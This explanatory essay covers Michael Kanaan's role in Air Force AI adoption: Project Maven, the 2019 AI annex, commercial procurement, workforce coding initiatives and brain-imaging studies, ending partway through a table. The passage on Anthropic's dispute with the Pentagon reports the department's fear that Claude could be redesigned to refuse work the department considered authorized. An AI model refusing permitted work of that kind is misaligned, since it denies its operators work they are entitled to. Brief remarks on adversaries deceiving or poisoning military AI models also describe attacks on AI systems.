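# Michael Kanaan on bringing artificial intelligence into the US Air Force and the Pentagon

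## Kanaan's career in military AI and the record of his public views

Michael Kanaan is a United States Air Force intelligence officer and an advocate of artificial intelligence (AI) in the military. He led AI work for Air Force intelligence, co-chaired the team that wrote the service's 2019 AI strategy, and helped run a research programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2020 he published *T-Minus AI*, a book for general readers. Most of his public remarks are about how a very large organisation that already has huge amounts of data and capable people can make everyday use of a technology built mostly by private companies.

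Kanaan came to AI from intelligence work. "I'm not a computer scientist," he said in *The Language of AI with Michael Kanaan* (2020), an episode of the US Army podcast The Convergence. He also predicted in the episode that the field's future stars would be sociologists and psychologists.

### What Kanaan means by AI

Kanaan used the mnemonic CATS to distinguish three things people may mean by "artificial intelligence": a concept, an application or a technique. He explained it in the OODA Loop podcast *Michael Kanaan, Author of T-Minus AI Discusses Artificial Intelligence and Global Power*. The concept is the broad idea of machines doing work that takes intelligence when people do it. An application is a particular use, such as a program that finds vehicles in drone video, and a technique is the method inside the program. The distinction matters somewhat in practice in a bureaucracy, because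 a general can ask for the concept and a contractor can sell a technique without either describing a job that needs doing.

Nearly everything Kanaan discussed relies on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in example data instead of following rules written by hand. Suppose an analyst wants software to find trucks in aerial video. The older method uses handwritten rules about shape, size and shadow, which tend to fail when the light or camera angle changes. With machine learning, people first mark the trucks in thousands of example frames. Training software then repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical settings until the model's answers come close to the marks, and developers test the result on frames not used in training. The branch that deals with images is called computer vision. Marine Corps Colonel Drew Cukor, quoted in *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate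 Finding Targets* (2022), described its military purpose as pulling "objects of interest" out of moving or still pictures.

Kanaan described AI in shorthand as "essentially pattern recognition". That description fits software that sorts and flags, which is what Air Force intelligence wanted, but AI as a concept is broader. Kanaan knew this, and remarked in a 2020 interview with VentureBeat that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, relied on brute force and arguably involved no machine learning. In the same interview he distinguished AI from automation. The two overlap, but an automated weapon can follow narrow, fixed rules without learning anything from data.

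### More imagery than analysts could watch

Air Force intelligence had a specific reason to want such software: drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch. The Pentagon had spent tens of billions of dollars on drones and their cameras during the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day and that a team of analysts working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of it. Nobody ever looked at most of the rest. For the part they did watch, analysts spent much of their time counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide.

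Jack Shanahan, the Air Force lieutenant general who directed the Pentagon's first large attempt to fix the problem, called the situation a "catastrophic success". He recalled in Sandhills Sentinel's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan on AI, the Pentagon & Why It Matters Here* that analysts stared at screens for 10 to 12 hours a day, and that perhaps two of those hours had life-or-death consequences. Hiring did not solve the problem, though by Allen's account the department had been hiring analysts as fast as it could for years.

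### Kanaan's early posts

Kanaan finished high school in Birmingham, Michigan, in 2007, went to the Air Force Academy and entered the service in about 2011. According to his speaker's biography for *Book Talk*, an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, his first job after the academy was at the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, where he ran a $75 million hyperspectral mission. Downtown Publications' *Michael Kanaan* (2024), a profile in his home-town magazine, reports that he started in a drone programme in Afghanistan, where he analysed intelligence to keep American personnel safe as they moved around. The two accounts may describe the same work, or two jobs close together.

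Hyperspectral imaging produces data that no one can interpret just by looking. An ordinary colour camera records three broad bands of light (red, green and blue) for each point in a picture. A hyperspectral sensor records a hundred or more narrow bands, many of them in the infrared, and so measures in detail how strongly the surface reflects each wavelength. These measurements differ between materials. Green paint and a green leaf may look alike to the eye but differ sharply in the infrared, so the method can pick out camouflage or disturbed soil. An image of a million points holds three million values in colour and 200 million in 200 bands, so software has to compare them.

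He next served as assistant director of operations for a geospatial intelligence squadron of 417 people. Geospatial intelligence is information about places and what happens in them, drawn mostly from imagery and maps. He then worked on the campaign against ISIS, the jihadist group that held parts of Iraq and Syria at the time. Kanaan told Downtown Publications that he headed target development in 2015 and 2016, which means assembling evidence that a building, vehicle or person can legitimately be attacked. CSIS gives his title as an information technology lead for an enterprise of 1,800 people that handled data discovery, analysis and targeting, though its biography doesn't suggest that all of them worked for him.

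Kanaan's biographies list the budgets and headcounts of these posts, so what he learned about data in them mostly has to be inferred. He came closest to explaining it himself in the Downtown Publications interview, where he said that he had watched machines get better at recognising images and thought this would save lives. Still, it is easy to see how the jobs might have led to his later preoccupations. Hyperspectral data are useless without software, employing a squadron of several hundred analysts to examine images is expensive, and targeting depends on combining information held by different organisations.

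### Project Maven

The Pentagon responded to the surplus with Project Maven, an effort begun in 2017 to apply machine learning to military imagery, starting with drone video. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set it up with a memo in late April of that year. Shanahan directed it, Cukor ran it day to day, and it started with six people. Outside experts had advised the department to begin with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Drone video seemed to fit that description. Three-person teams were analyzing it at the time, and the department planned to have software make a first pass so that analysts could spend their time confirming what it had flagged.

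According to Allen, people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the team's first training sets, and the goal was a million by the end of January 2018. Because the department's existing computers were nearly useless for training models, the team built its own clusters of graphics processors. It gave early versions of the algorithms to analysts who knew the drone feeds and changed its approach when they complained. In early December 2017, a little over six months after the project began, analysts were using the first algorithms on real missions against ISIS. The project cost about $70 million.

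In his article, published that same month, he described the results warmly. But Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that the team had several years of old footage and could use none of it because it did not work with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services labelled images so inconsistently that the team turned to companies instead, and some frustrated volunteers scrawled expletives on the pictures. Manson also traces the project to Work's worry about China, whose military had spent a decade studying American weaknesses. The Middle East came first because the drones were flying there. The early description of Maven focused on counting objects in video, but founders told her that they had always had targeting in mind. Every US combatant command now uses a descendant of the system.

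Kanaan was probably involved in this early on, but the public record does not establish his role. VentureBeat introduced him in 2020 as a founding member of Project Maven, though one journalist's introduction is weak evidence. Allen did not name the six founders, but he said that none of them was an expert in AI or even in computer science, which would fit Kanaan. The biographies used by CSIS and his publisher, BenBella Books, do not mention Maven. That is odd for so prominent a credit, unless he or the Air Force preferred not to advertise it after Google's employees had revolted against their company's work on the project.

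### From the ISR flight plan to the AI team

Maven dealt with one kind of sensor, but in 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), announced a plan for all of Air Force intelligence. The chief of staff had asked whether an organisation shaped by years of counter-insurgency was ready for a rival such as China or Russia, which could shoot down slow aircraft, and Jamieson's team concluded that it was not. She explained in Air Force Magazine's *PED is Dead* that the service relied on separate platforms that each collected one type of intelligence, such as intercepted signals or photographs, and then passed it through a slow series of steps that needed a great many people.

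The title of that article refers to processing, exploitation and dissemination, the military's term for turning raw sensor data into something a commander can read. Jamieson expected sensors with built-in machine intelligence to do the processing and exploitation, and perhaps the dissemination too. She also wanted to link the sensors. *Next Generation ISR Dominance Flight Plan*, the unclassified summary of the document, called for a "collaborative sensing grid" that would join government and commercial sources across air, space and cyberspace. The service would first use public information, such as social media posts, to decide where to point its scarcer and more capable sensors. Jamieson's target for 2028 was more and better intelligence from fewer airmen, which she said would require computing infrastructure, a new data strategy and faster prototyping.

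Several of these ideas appear later in Kanaan's talks, but there is no evidence that he helped design the plan. His name does not appear in Jamieson's summary or the Air Force Magazine report. He did work in the same part of the Pentagon, where he had moved after the ISIS campaign, and in December 2018 Inside Defense gave his title as ISR enterprise lead for AI and machine learning.

By then his responsibilities had spread beyond intelligence. In November 2018, Air Force leaders created a cross-functional team for AI, which Kanaan announced at a conference that Pomerleau (2018) covered for the trade publication C4ISRNET. The team was to have 22 members, drawn from headquarters, the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere, and would study AI in areas including legal work, personnel, maintenance and intelligence. Its main task was to write an AI strategy. Kanaan boasted a little that the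 team would meet within 30 days of its creation, when Project Maven had needed nearly four months. He was one of three co-chairs, along with the service's deputy chief technology officer and a member of the group working on command and control. Later biographies made his role sound more senior, with CSIS calling him the Air Force's "first chairperson" of AI.

The team had grown to 26 by the autumn of 2019, when the Air Force published its strategy as an annex to the Defense Department's own. Kanaan then became director of operations at the AI Accelerator, the joint programme with MIT. AI Magazine's *Michael Kanaan* credits him with four years as co-chair before the move, but this cannot be right because the team began in November 2018. Four years is about the length of his whole stay at the Pentagon. By April 2024 he was a major and back in Washington in his last publicly traceable post,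 deputy chief information officer of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which now oversees AI for the whole department.

### The record of his views

Apart from his book and the 2019 annex, which was a team's work, Kanaan's views are recorded mainly in podcasts, interviews and short press reports of conference remarks. The readily available record contains no articles under his own byline. The closest is Breese's *Open Code*, a feature in the Air Force's own magazine that quotes him at length on programming skills. The press reports can be very brief. DSIAC's *The Air Force’s Five Principles to Advance Artificial Intelligence*, for example, records little from his appearance at a Washington conference in June 2019 beyond his statement that the service would soon declassify its strategy.

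Even Kanaan's role in that strategy is reported inconsistently. SXSW's *Michael Kanaan*, a festival speaker page, describes him as responsible for "authoring" the Air Force's AI strategies, though SXSW notes that participants supply such descriptions themselves. Nextgov's *Episode 7* (2019) instead has "authorizing", but a captain does not authorize strategy for an entire service. In a podcast that October, Kanaan said "when we wrote that strategy", which is probably the fairest account because it presents the work as shared.

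That podcast, Accenture Federal Services' *Exploring AI in Government*, is the fullest statement of his views on adoption, but it needs to be read with some care because Accenture sells AI services to federal agencies. The company paid for the series, its chief technology officer co-hosted it, and Nextgov carried the episodes labeled "sponsor content". The hosts asked Kanaan once how far along the Air Force was, and he described what it would do over the next year and a half. They did not ask what had failed or what anything had cost, and they closed by calling him a visionary. Kanaan was arguing, among other things, that the military should make itself easier for private companies to work with, so he and the hosts had little to disagree about.

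Other venues had interests of their own. DataRobot, which interviewed him about the book, sells machine learning software, and Capital Factory, a Texas firm that backs start-ups, presented his session at SXSW. The Air Force published *The Debrief Podcast*, in which he explained what AI is to his interviewer, Staff Sergeant Robinson. Kanaan was himself a serving officer describing programmes he had helped to start. The record is therefore good evidence of what he believed and wanted colleagues to believe, but much weaker evidence that the programmes worked.

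Most of the remarks also date from between late 2018 and the end of 2020, before ChatGPT and the rush of interest that followed. In 2019 he was excited by systems that had learned to play the computer games StarCraft and Dota. By his 2024 interview with Downtown Publications, he was worried about deepfakes and generative AI, and whether people would still be able to tell what was real.

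## Commercial technology, usable data and wider access to AI

The strategy that Kanaan's team wrote, the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Annex to The Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019), is only a few pages long. The chief of staff, General David Goldfein, and the acting secretary, Matt Donovan, signed it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Strategy Provides Pathway for AI Rollout*, and the service published it on September 12 of that year. It has five principles, or "focus areas":

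1. Drive down technological barriers to entry, mainly by buying commercial technology and accepting commercial standards.
2. Treat data as a strategic asset.
3. Democratize access to AI, so that units can use public algorithms and share their own.
4. Recruit and train a workforce with digital skills, partly through the Computer Language Initiative.
5. Increase transparency and cooperation with allies, other agencies, companies and universities.

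Under each principle, the team listed objectives and the offices responsible for them. The public text contains no budget or deadlines. A separate appendix, which the Air Force did not release with it, covers priorities and prototypes.

Kanaan had been presenting the same five points in talks since at least June 2019, and the order hardly changed, but his account of the third point did. In June, as C4ISRNET reported, he talked about looking past the top one percent of the workforce to the other 99 percent. By the October podcast with Accenture Federal Services, he was talking about the millions of algorithms that private developers had already made public, which is closer to the annex. The annex is more cautious than he usually was in public. It calls for commercial buying to proceed "with due regard to supply chain safety, security, and trust" and warns that enemies would try to deceive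 AI systems. Reports of his talks contain little about either concern.

### The case for commercial products

Kanaan's argument about buying technology starts from the claim that the Air Force has the same jobs as the private sector. He said in the podcast that people forget this, and he mentioned finance, personnel and health care. If the work is the same, software that a bank or an airline uses for it should suit the Air Force too. He went further at a conference in December 2019, where MeriTalk reported him as saying that AI's basic capabilities stay the same even if its uses across government look different, and that most of the solutions already exist commercially. This is roughly right about technique. A model that finds cracks in a pipeline learns in the same way as one that finds cracks in a wing. But the consequences of a mistake can be very different, and his list of Air Force jobs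 also included drone surveillance and flying aircraft, which less closely resemble civilian work.

His second premise was the slogan "unclassified does not mean unsecure". Classification is a judgment of how much harm releasing information would do to national security, while security depends on who can get into the system holding it, how well that system encrypts files and how fast its operators repair flaws. A bank's unclassified network can therefore be better defended than a classified one running old software with known flaws. Kanaan concluded that the military should accept commercial standards instead of making companies rebuild their products.

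The slogan is true, but unclassified does not mean secure either, so someone still has to check, which can be slow. The Pentagon announced a partnership with OpenAI early in 2026. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT joined the list of tools approved for unclassified work only at the end of August, after months of security testing. The approval covers controlled unclassified information, according to Oliverio (2026) in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*. This includes material such as personnel records, which are not secret but which the government must still protect.

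The third premise concerns price. Kanaan said the worst thing an organisation can do is to be "the sole developer and consumer of a technology that's wildly expensive". To use invented figures, if a program costs $20 million to write and has one customer, that customer has to cover the full cost, plus profit. With a thousand customers, each one's share of the cost is $20,000, and they split the cost of later repairs in the same way. Suppose also that a company must spend $10 million adapting its product to military systems before it knows whether it will win the contract. If its chance of winning is one in two, it needs to make $20 million from each win to break even. Large defence contractors can absorb such losses between wins, but a start-up may not survive one. Kanaan wanted the Air Force to "take back risk" of this kind from its suppliers.

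Kanaan was mostly asking the Air Force to do what the law already required. In 1994 Congress told federal agencies to prefer commercial products, and the annex refers to existing statutory obligations to embrace them. In another 2019 talk, reported in GovLoop's *Key Official Shares Air Force's 5 AI Priorities*, he allowed for exceptions by saying that the service should accept commercial solutions "where appropriate", but immediately added that it had no reason to see itself as "special, unique or bespoke".

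### "Hacking the bureaucracy"

Kanaan said in the podcast that his favourite line about the Air Force's progress was "we're hacking the bureaucracy". He did not mean breaking rules. He said bureaucracy "exists for a good reason", because it measures whether people do what they promised and makes them exercise due diligence. In his view, people who complain about the acquisition system often don't understand it, and they have to understand it before they can hack it.

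His proposal was fairly dull, as he admitted. The team would provide infrastructure, data and software so that airmen could experiment and fail without much harm. The idea seems to be that a unit with an approved place to run software does not need a new approval for every trial. But he did not name any rule he would drop or keep. This matters because a review that pointlessly delays a scheduling tool can be necessary for software that picks out targets.

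### An invented example

Suppose an aircraft maintenance squadron buys a commercial tool that airlines already use to recognise corrosion in photographs. A mechanic photographs a panel, the picture goes to the vendor's cloud servers, and a few seconds later the tool outlines the patches it rates as corroded. The photographs are unclassified, and a mechanic inspects the panel before anyone replaces it. The squadron pays about what the airlines pay and gets the same updates. All three of Kanaan's premises hold here, and a special military version would waste money.

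An intelligence squadron then asks for the same tool to find damaged runways in classified reconnaissance images. Those images can't go to the vendor's cloud, so the vendor has to install the software on a network with no internet connection. Its engineers need security clearances to fix faults there, and someone has to retest every update before installing it. The model also performs badly at first, because it was trained on close-up pictures of metal, and the new images show concrete from high above. Analysts with clearances must label fresh examples. The vendor may not be able to offer the improved model to its other customers, since a model's settings can preserve traces of the pictures it learned from. The vendor now maintains a separate product for a single buyer, the arrangement Kanaan warned against, even though nobody made a foolish decision. The squadron still saved some work by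 starting with an existing tool.

Classification remains a practical obstacle. The trade publication GovConWire reported in 2026 that AI needs large pools of data, but classification still divides the Air Force's data into silos. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) that the Pentagon now also plans to put commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks, and even into its most restricted programmes. So commercial AI can run on classified networks, but it won't necessarily keep the price and speed that made it attractive.

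Unlike a tool that finds corrosion for an airline, the runway tool also has to cope with deliberate deception. An air force under attack may paint false craters on a good runway or cover real ones. If the tool is on sale or uses a public algorithm, the enemy can get a copy and test disguises until one works. Someone could also plant misleading pictures in public training data. The annex acknowledged that adversaries would have access to the same technology. It asked for outputs to carry "full provenance", a record of where they came from, and promised to develop defences against deception "over time". A bespoke model can be fooled too, so this is not a decisive reason to avoid commercial ones, although the enemy can't buy a bespoke model to test disguises on.

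### Dependence on suppliers

Kanaan's case for commercial technology leaves out the power a customer can lose by buying what everyone else buys. A sole customer pays too much but has power over its supplier, while one customer among thousands usually has to accept the seller's conditions. In his 2019 talks, Kanaan described the Air Force's demands as keeping suppliers away, even though Google's retreat from Project Maven the year before had shown that a supplier might choose to leave.

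Until 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model that the Pentagon allowed on its classified network, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026), and the military had combined it with Maven's software in the war with Iran. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

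Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post drawing on the later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the new term. The company refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

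Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California ruled that a parallel designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington, considering a different law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 the company asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one.

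In May the Pentagon responded by announcing agreements with eight other companies for classified work, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, rather than building its own models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". That seems right, since the dispute is a stronger argument against having one supplier than against buying commercially. But several suppliers can adopt similar conditions, and a unit that has built its procedures around one model can't replace it quickly.

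### Turning work into data

Kanaan conceded that the second principle, treating data as a strategic asset, sounded "a little bit pedantic". He explained it by adapting the riddle about a tree falling in a forest, saying the question now is whether anything was there to measure it.

If a mechanic records a fuel pump replacement on a whiteboard, the record is lost once someone wipes the board. If she types "pump bad, swapped" into a notes field, a colleague can read it later, but ordinary software can't easily count it or compare it with other repairs. To train a model that predicts pump failures, the Air Force needs a row for each replacement, with separate columns for the aircraft, part number, flying hours and fault, and all bases have to use the same part numbers. Computers "see the world through rows and columns", Kanaan said, and people find new patterns when they can compare one set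 of records with another, such as pump failures with weather reports. Language models have made the notes field much more useful than it was in 2019, because they can pull the part and the fault out of untidy text.

The annex's objectives follow the same steps. The U.S. Air Force was to digitize everyday work, set quality standards for training data, and keep the data in searchable stores open to anyone with the right credentials. It also wanted "government-purpose data rights", which let the government use data from a contractor's system and pass it to another contractor for government work. Without such rights, the Air Force might need a manufacturer's permission to train a model on the maintenance records of an aircraft it owns. Kanaan returned to the subject after he moved to the AI Accelerator, advising officials in ExecutiveGov's *Michael Kanaan on Air Force’s Need for High-Quality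 AI Training Data* to set policies for the words "training" and "quality data" in their contracts.

This is probably the soundest of his arguments, and Project Maven's years of unusable footage had already shown what happens when it is ignored. He said less about who records the data. Mechanics must spend time filling in each extra column, and the benefit may go to analysts they never meet. Senior support may help, and he credited the Air Force's chief data officers, who reported to the under secretary, with making AI programmes credible.

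The day after the annex came out, Lindsey Sheppard, an outside expert at CSIS, assessed it in CSIS's *Fly-Fight-AI*. She praised its support for open-source software, since military buyers had often assumed that only classified or single-supplier products were secure. Her main complaint was that she found no explicit commitment to modernize the Air Force's information technology, which she considered as necessary as data. The Pentagon's planned cloud computing contract, JEDI, was stalled at the time, and she warned that the services might build their own custom computing systems while they waited.

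Her criticism is fair, though the gap was partly one of wording. The annex includes an objective on renting software and infrastructure as services, and the Air Force had published a separate paper on its computer systems that July. Kanaan also put infrastructure first when he listed what the team would provide. But the objective came with no money to buy servers.

### From 50,000 users to more than a million

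The third principle, access for everyone, made little visible progress for years. Michael said in August 2025 that fewer than 50,000 people in a workforce of 3 million, under 2 percent, used any AI application in their jobs (Aerospace America). In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Two months later it had more than a million users, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Defense Department. An official told a DefenseScoop audience at a public event that the site had over 1.2 million users by late April 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026).

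In September Mazol gave a total of 1.7 million. About half a million of them, he said, used generative AI "pretty much every day".

Some of these figures conflict. Mazol put the number of users at the start of the second Trump administration at 80,000, more than Michael's figure for seven months later. In June Michael spoke of 1.5 million people using AI "every day", three times as many as Mazol counted in September. That same month Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly number larger than Mazol's total. Mazol's estimate is the most useful because he separated people who had tried the site from those who relied on it. Even his lower number, about one in six of the workforce, is at least ten times the figure for August 2025.

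Michael's explanation of the rise sounds a lot like Kanaan's first principle. DefenseScoop (2026) reported him saying that people had not known where to go for AI or what they could use it for, and that "the rules were unclear". Mazol added that the department had previously relied on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. So a commercial product that was easy to find and cleared for use did in a few months what in-house tools had not. But the commercial models were also far better than anything Kanaan could have bought in 2019, and Hegseth was pressing people to use them, so the numbers don't show how much each factor contributed.

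They also don't show how much the work improved. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that an Army corps had written a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of nine to twelve months, which is impressive if the orders were as good. Most of the benefit may come from routine work of that kind. Sweeney, in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, argues that the service will gain most by spreading AI through its units to take over simple, tedious tasks, and wants engineers placed in those units to build the tools. Sheppard's worry about computing has returned in a new form. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that neither the department nor industry had enough computing capacity for all the AI they were adding.

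The growth came after a reorganization that two former officials expected to slow it. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO, which had reported to the department's top leaders, into Michael's research and engineering office. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, objected that this would mark AI as an experiment when the real difficulty was getting proven tools into general use. Radha Plumb had run the CDAO, so she had a stake in its standing, but she also knew how often pilot projects had stalled. The prediction looks wrong so far for office chatbots. It may still prove right for command systems, which take much longer to connect and aren't measured by user counts.

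### The Air Force's 2026 strategy

In August 2025, Michael called for the department to be "AI-first", meaning that people should consider AI in every new thing they do. Hegseth made the phrase official policy in January 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force IT Leaders Adopt Commercial-First Strategy*, Hegseth also ordered acquisition offices in November 2025 to look to commercial products first, and one Air Force technology director then set a target of "95 percent out of the box".

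The Department of the Air Force (2026) then issued its own AI strategy, cleared for publication in April. Much of it would have been familiar to Kanaan's team. It treats data as a strategic asset, gives priority to proven commercial products and reserves bespoke development for capabilities "unique to the warfighting mission". That boundary is clearer than "where appropriate" and would separate the two halves of the invented example reasonably well.

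It departs from Kanaan most sharply on bureaucracy. Kanaan wanted people to understand why a rule existed before they worked around it, whereas in 2026 the service will challenge any rule that doesn't add direct value for the people who fight. Its Data and AI Board is to turn from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal", and a Pentagon board can waive requirements that are not in law. Testers are to gather enough evidence for a quick decision on fielding, with more assurance for riskier missions.

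The strategy also addresses the dispute over suppliers' conditions: the service will favour vendors whose models it can use "for any lawful purpose". This prevents suppliers from vetoing lawful uses, but it may exclude a company with the best product, and it fits poorly with the plan to work closely with the leading AI laboratories.

There is no evidence that Kanaan was responsible for any of this. The strategy does not name him, and the 2019 annex is not among the four documents it lists as guides. Similar advice about data and commercial software was common across government by then, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of his influence.

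## Programming as a foreign language and AI education for the whole force

The fourth principle of the 2019 annex, on the workforce, led to Kanaan's most specific proposal. He wanted the Air Force to treat programming languages the way it treats foreign languages, and the proposal became the Computer Language Initiative.

The military has a system for finding people who speak useful languages. The Defense Language Aptitude Battery (DLAB) measures how easily someone could learn a foreign language, and a good score can lead to training. The Defense Language Proficiency Test (DLPT) measures how well someone knows one. Airmen with high enough DLPT scores qualify for certain assignments, and if the military needs the language, they also get extra pay that rises with their fluency. An engine mechanic who grew up speaking Pashto can prove it, earn more for it and come to the attention of a unit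 that needs a Pashto speaker, but a mechanic who had taught himself Python could do none of this. Kanaan told Accenture Federal Services that the tests and payments did not cover computer languages, and he wanted to correct this "hold over from an earlier analog age".

Kanaan reasoned that the department rewards foreign languages because it needs them, and that it needs programming just as much. He pointed out to Breese that Python, Java and C++ also have their own vocabulary and grammar. He therefore thought the Air Force should test for them, record who knows them and reward those people in the same way. But he called computer languages "constrained" and human ones "unconstrained". A Python program with a missing bracket won't run, whereas a Pashto speaker will usually understand a visitor who gets a verb ending wrong.

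An employer has reason to test and pay for a scarce, useful skill whether or not it resembles a language, and the military already pays extra to pilots and doctors. Programming's resemblance to a foreign language in vocabulary and grammar matters mainly for the aptitude test. Breese reported that the types of test that identify promising language students can also identify promising coders, a claim that psychologists can check.

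Chief Master Sergeant Mark Allen, the senior enlisted adviser for ISR in Air Force intelligence, had similar ideas to Kanaan's. In Defense One's *The Future Airman is a Hacker* (2018), he asked when the service would give airmen credit for expertise they already had.

### From a pilot to an act of Congress

Kanaan announced a pilot while he was the AI lead for Air Force intelligence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Looking for Airmen Who Speak Computer*, the organisers would choose participants and then look for "compelling mission sets" where coding could help, such as personnel databases or target management. The pilot would start in about 90 days, and six to eight months later the Air Force would consider creating new posts.

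The service planned to run it through the Language Enabled Airman Program, which supports airmen who use foreign languages alongside their main jobs. This was sensible because its staff already knew how to keep track of scattered people with a secondary skill. McCurry and Quiller later reported in *LEAP scholars equipped with skills that cannot be 'just-in-time' trained* that the program had more than 3,410 members in 93 languages.

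The Air Force also put a self-assessment on its personnel website. Airmen in any career field could report which computer languages they knew, and the service might then offer them temporary assignments. In *Computer Language Self-Assessment gives Reserve Citizen Airmen unique opportunities*, Dupree mentions the chief data office as one possible host, along with earlier projects that had used data to cut the cost of preventive maintenance.

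Kanaan said in the podcast that over 2,700 airmen had come forward, about 0.6 percent of the 450,000 people he said were in the Air Force. The list was better than none, but it was rough because nobody had tested the airmen, and someone who had finished one online course could sign up alongside a professional developer. Kanaan said that testing was the next step and that the Air Force still had to work out what proficiency in a computer language meant.

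Congress then turned much of the idea into law. Section 241 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, U.S. Congress' *Measuring and incentivizing programming proficiency*, took effect on January 1, 2021, and gave the secretary of defense two years to do three things:

- adapt civilian certification programmes into tests of coding and AI competency, with hands-on coding challenges, that measure skill with machine learning tools much as the DLPT measures foreign languages;
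- record the results as the department records language scores, and take them into account when assigning people;
- reward those who do well and make their skills available, including with incentive pay.

The section also created a special payment of up to 20 percent of basic pay, but only for civilian employees whose duties require a programming language that the secretary has listed. The official text places this clause right after the U.S. Code's *Foreign language proficiency* provisions, and its drafters evidently copied from them. The wording is almost the same as in the clause on foreign-language pay, except that the programming version leaves payment to the secretary's "sole and exclusive discretion". The law therefore requires the tests, records and rewards, but this payment is optional.

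Kanaan probably had some part in this. Jason Brown, who worked at Google and called Kanaan a good friend, wrote on LinkedIn that there was "a long story behind this section" that either of them could tell. Gilbert reproduced the post in *NDAA requires DOD to ‘leverage existing civilian software development and software architecture’*. Brown also credited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it. Robert Work, the founder of Project Maven, said on the commission's behalf that the military had a lot of talent "that we just aren't aware of". The consulting firm WestExec quoted him as saying that the commission wanted a programming test for people already serving and questions on computational thinking in the aptitude tests for recruits.

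It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever carried out section 241 in full. The services' own news stories describe much smaller efforts. *Project NEXUS* (Fetter, 2019) reported on 18 people who spent July to November 2019 learning software and data skills in Austin. The Supra Coder course required a competency test and a commander's approval, and the Air Force Reserve had two graduates in September 2021, according to *The only two “Supra Coders” in the Air Force Reserve* (Casciotta, 2021). As for new posts, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mulling New Career Fields for Coders, Data Analysts* reported only that the Air Force was considering them.

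### How far the analogy holds

Kanaan supported the comparison with neuroscience, saying in the podcast that a study had found five areas of the brain active when people learn a foreign language, and three of the same areas active with computer languages. He didn't name the study, but he was probably thinking of a 2014 experiment by Siegmund, Kästner and colleagues, in *Understanding Understanding Source Code with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. They scanned the brains of 17 students working out what short Java programs would print. For comparison, the students also looked for missing brackets and similar errors in the same programs, which they could do without understanding the code. Five areas were more active during comprehension, and earlier research had tied three of those to language.

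If this is the study, Kanaan remembered the numbers but mixed up what they referred to. All five brain areas were active when people read code, and the people scanned were not learning any language.

The experiment also had a weakness, which its designers acknowledged. Most brain areas take part in several kinds of thinking, so activity in an area that helps with language doesn't prove that a person is using language. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, addressed this by first mapping each participant's language areas, using sentences and strings of made-up words. They used a memory task to locate a separate network that becomes active during many kinds of demanding mental work. Then 24 adults read problems in Python, and 19 read problems in ScratchJr, a picture-based programming language for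 young children. They also read similar problems in ordinary English.

Code strongly activated the general-purpose network on both sides of the brain. The language areas responded much more weakly to code than to the English versions, and their response to ScratchJr was not reliably stronger than their response to made-up words. A companion paper, *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, also found little overlap with language areas. This is fairly strong evidence against Kanaan's claim about the brain. However, all the participants already knew the programming language, and Ivanova and colleagues left open whether language helps people while they learn.

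In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (2020), Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues tested 36 adults who had never programmed. The tests included a civilian counterpart of the DLAB. The participants then took ten 45-minute sessions of an online Python course, after which they had half an hour to program a game of rock-paper-scissors and took a multiple-choice test. The table gives the correlations between the earlier tests and the results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

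| Test before the course | Speed of learning | Quality of the program | Multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
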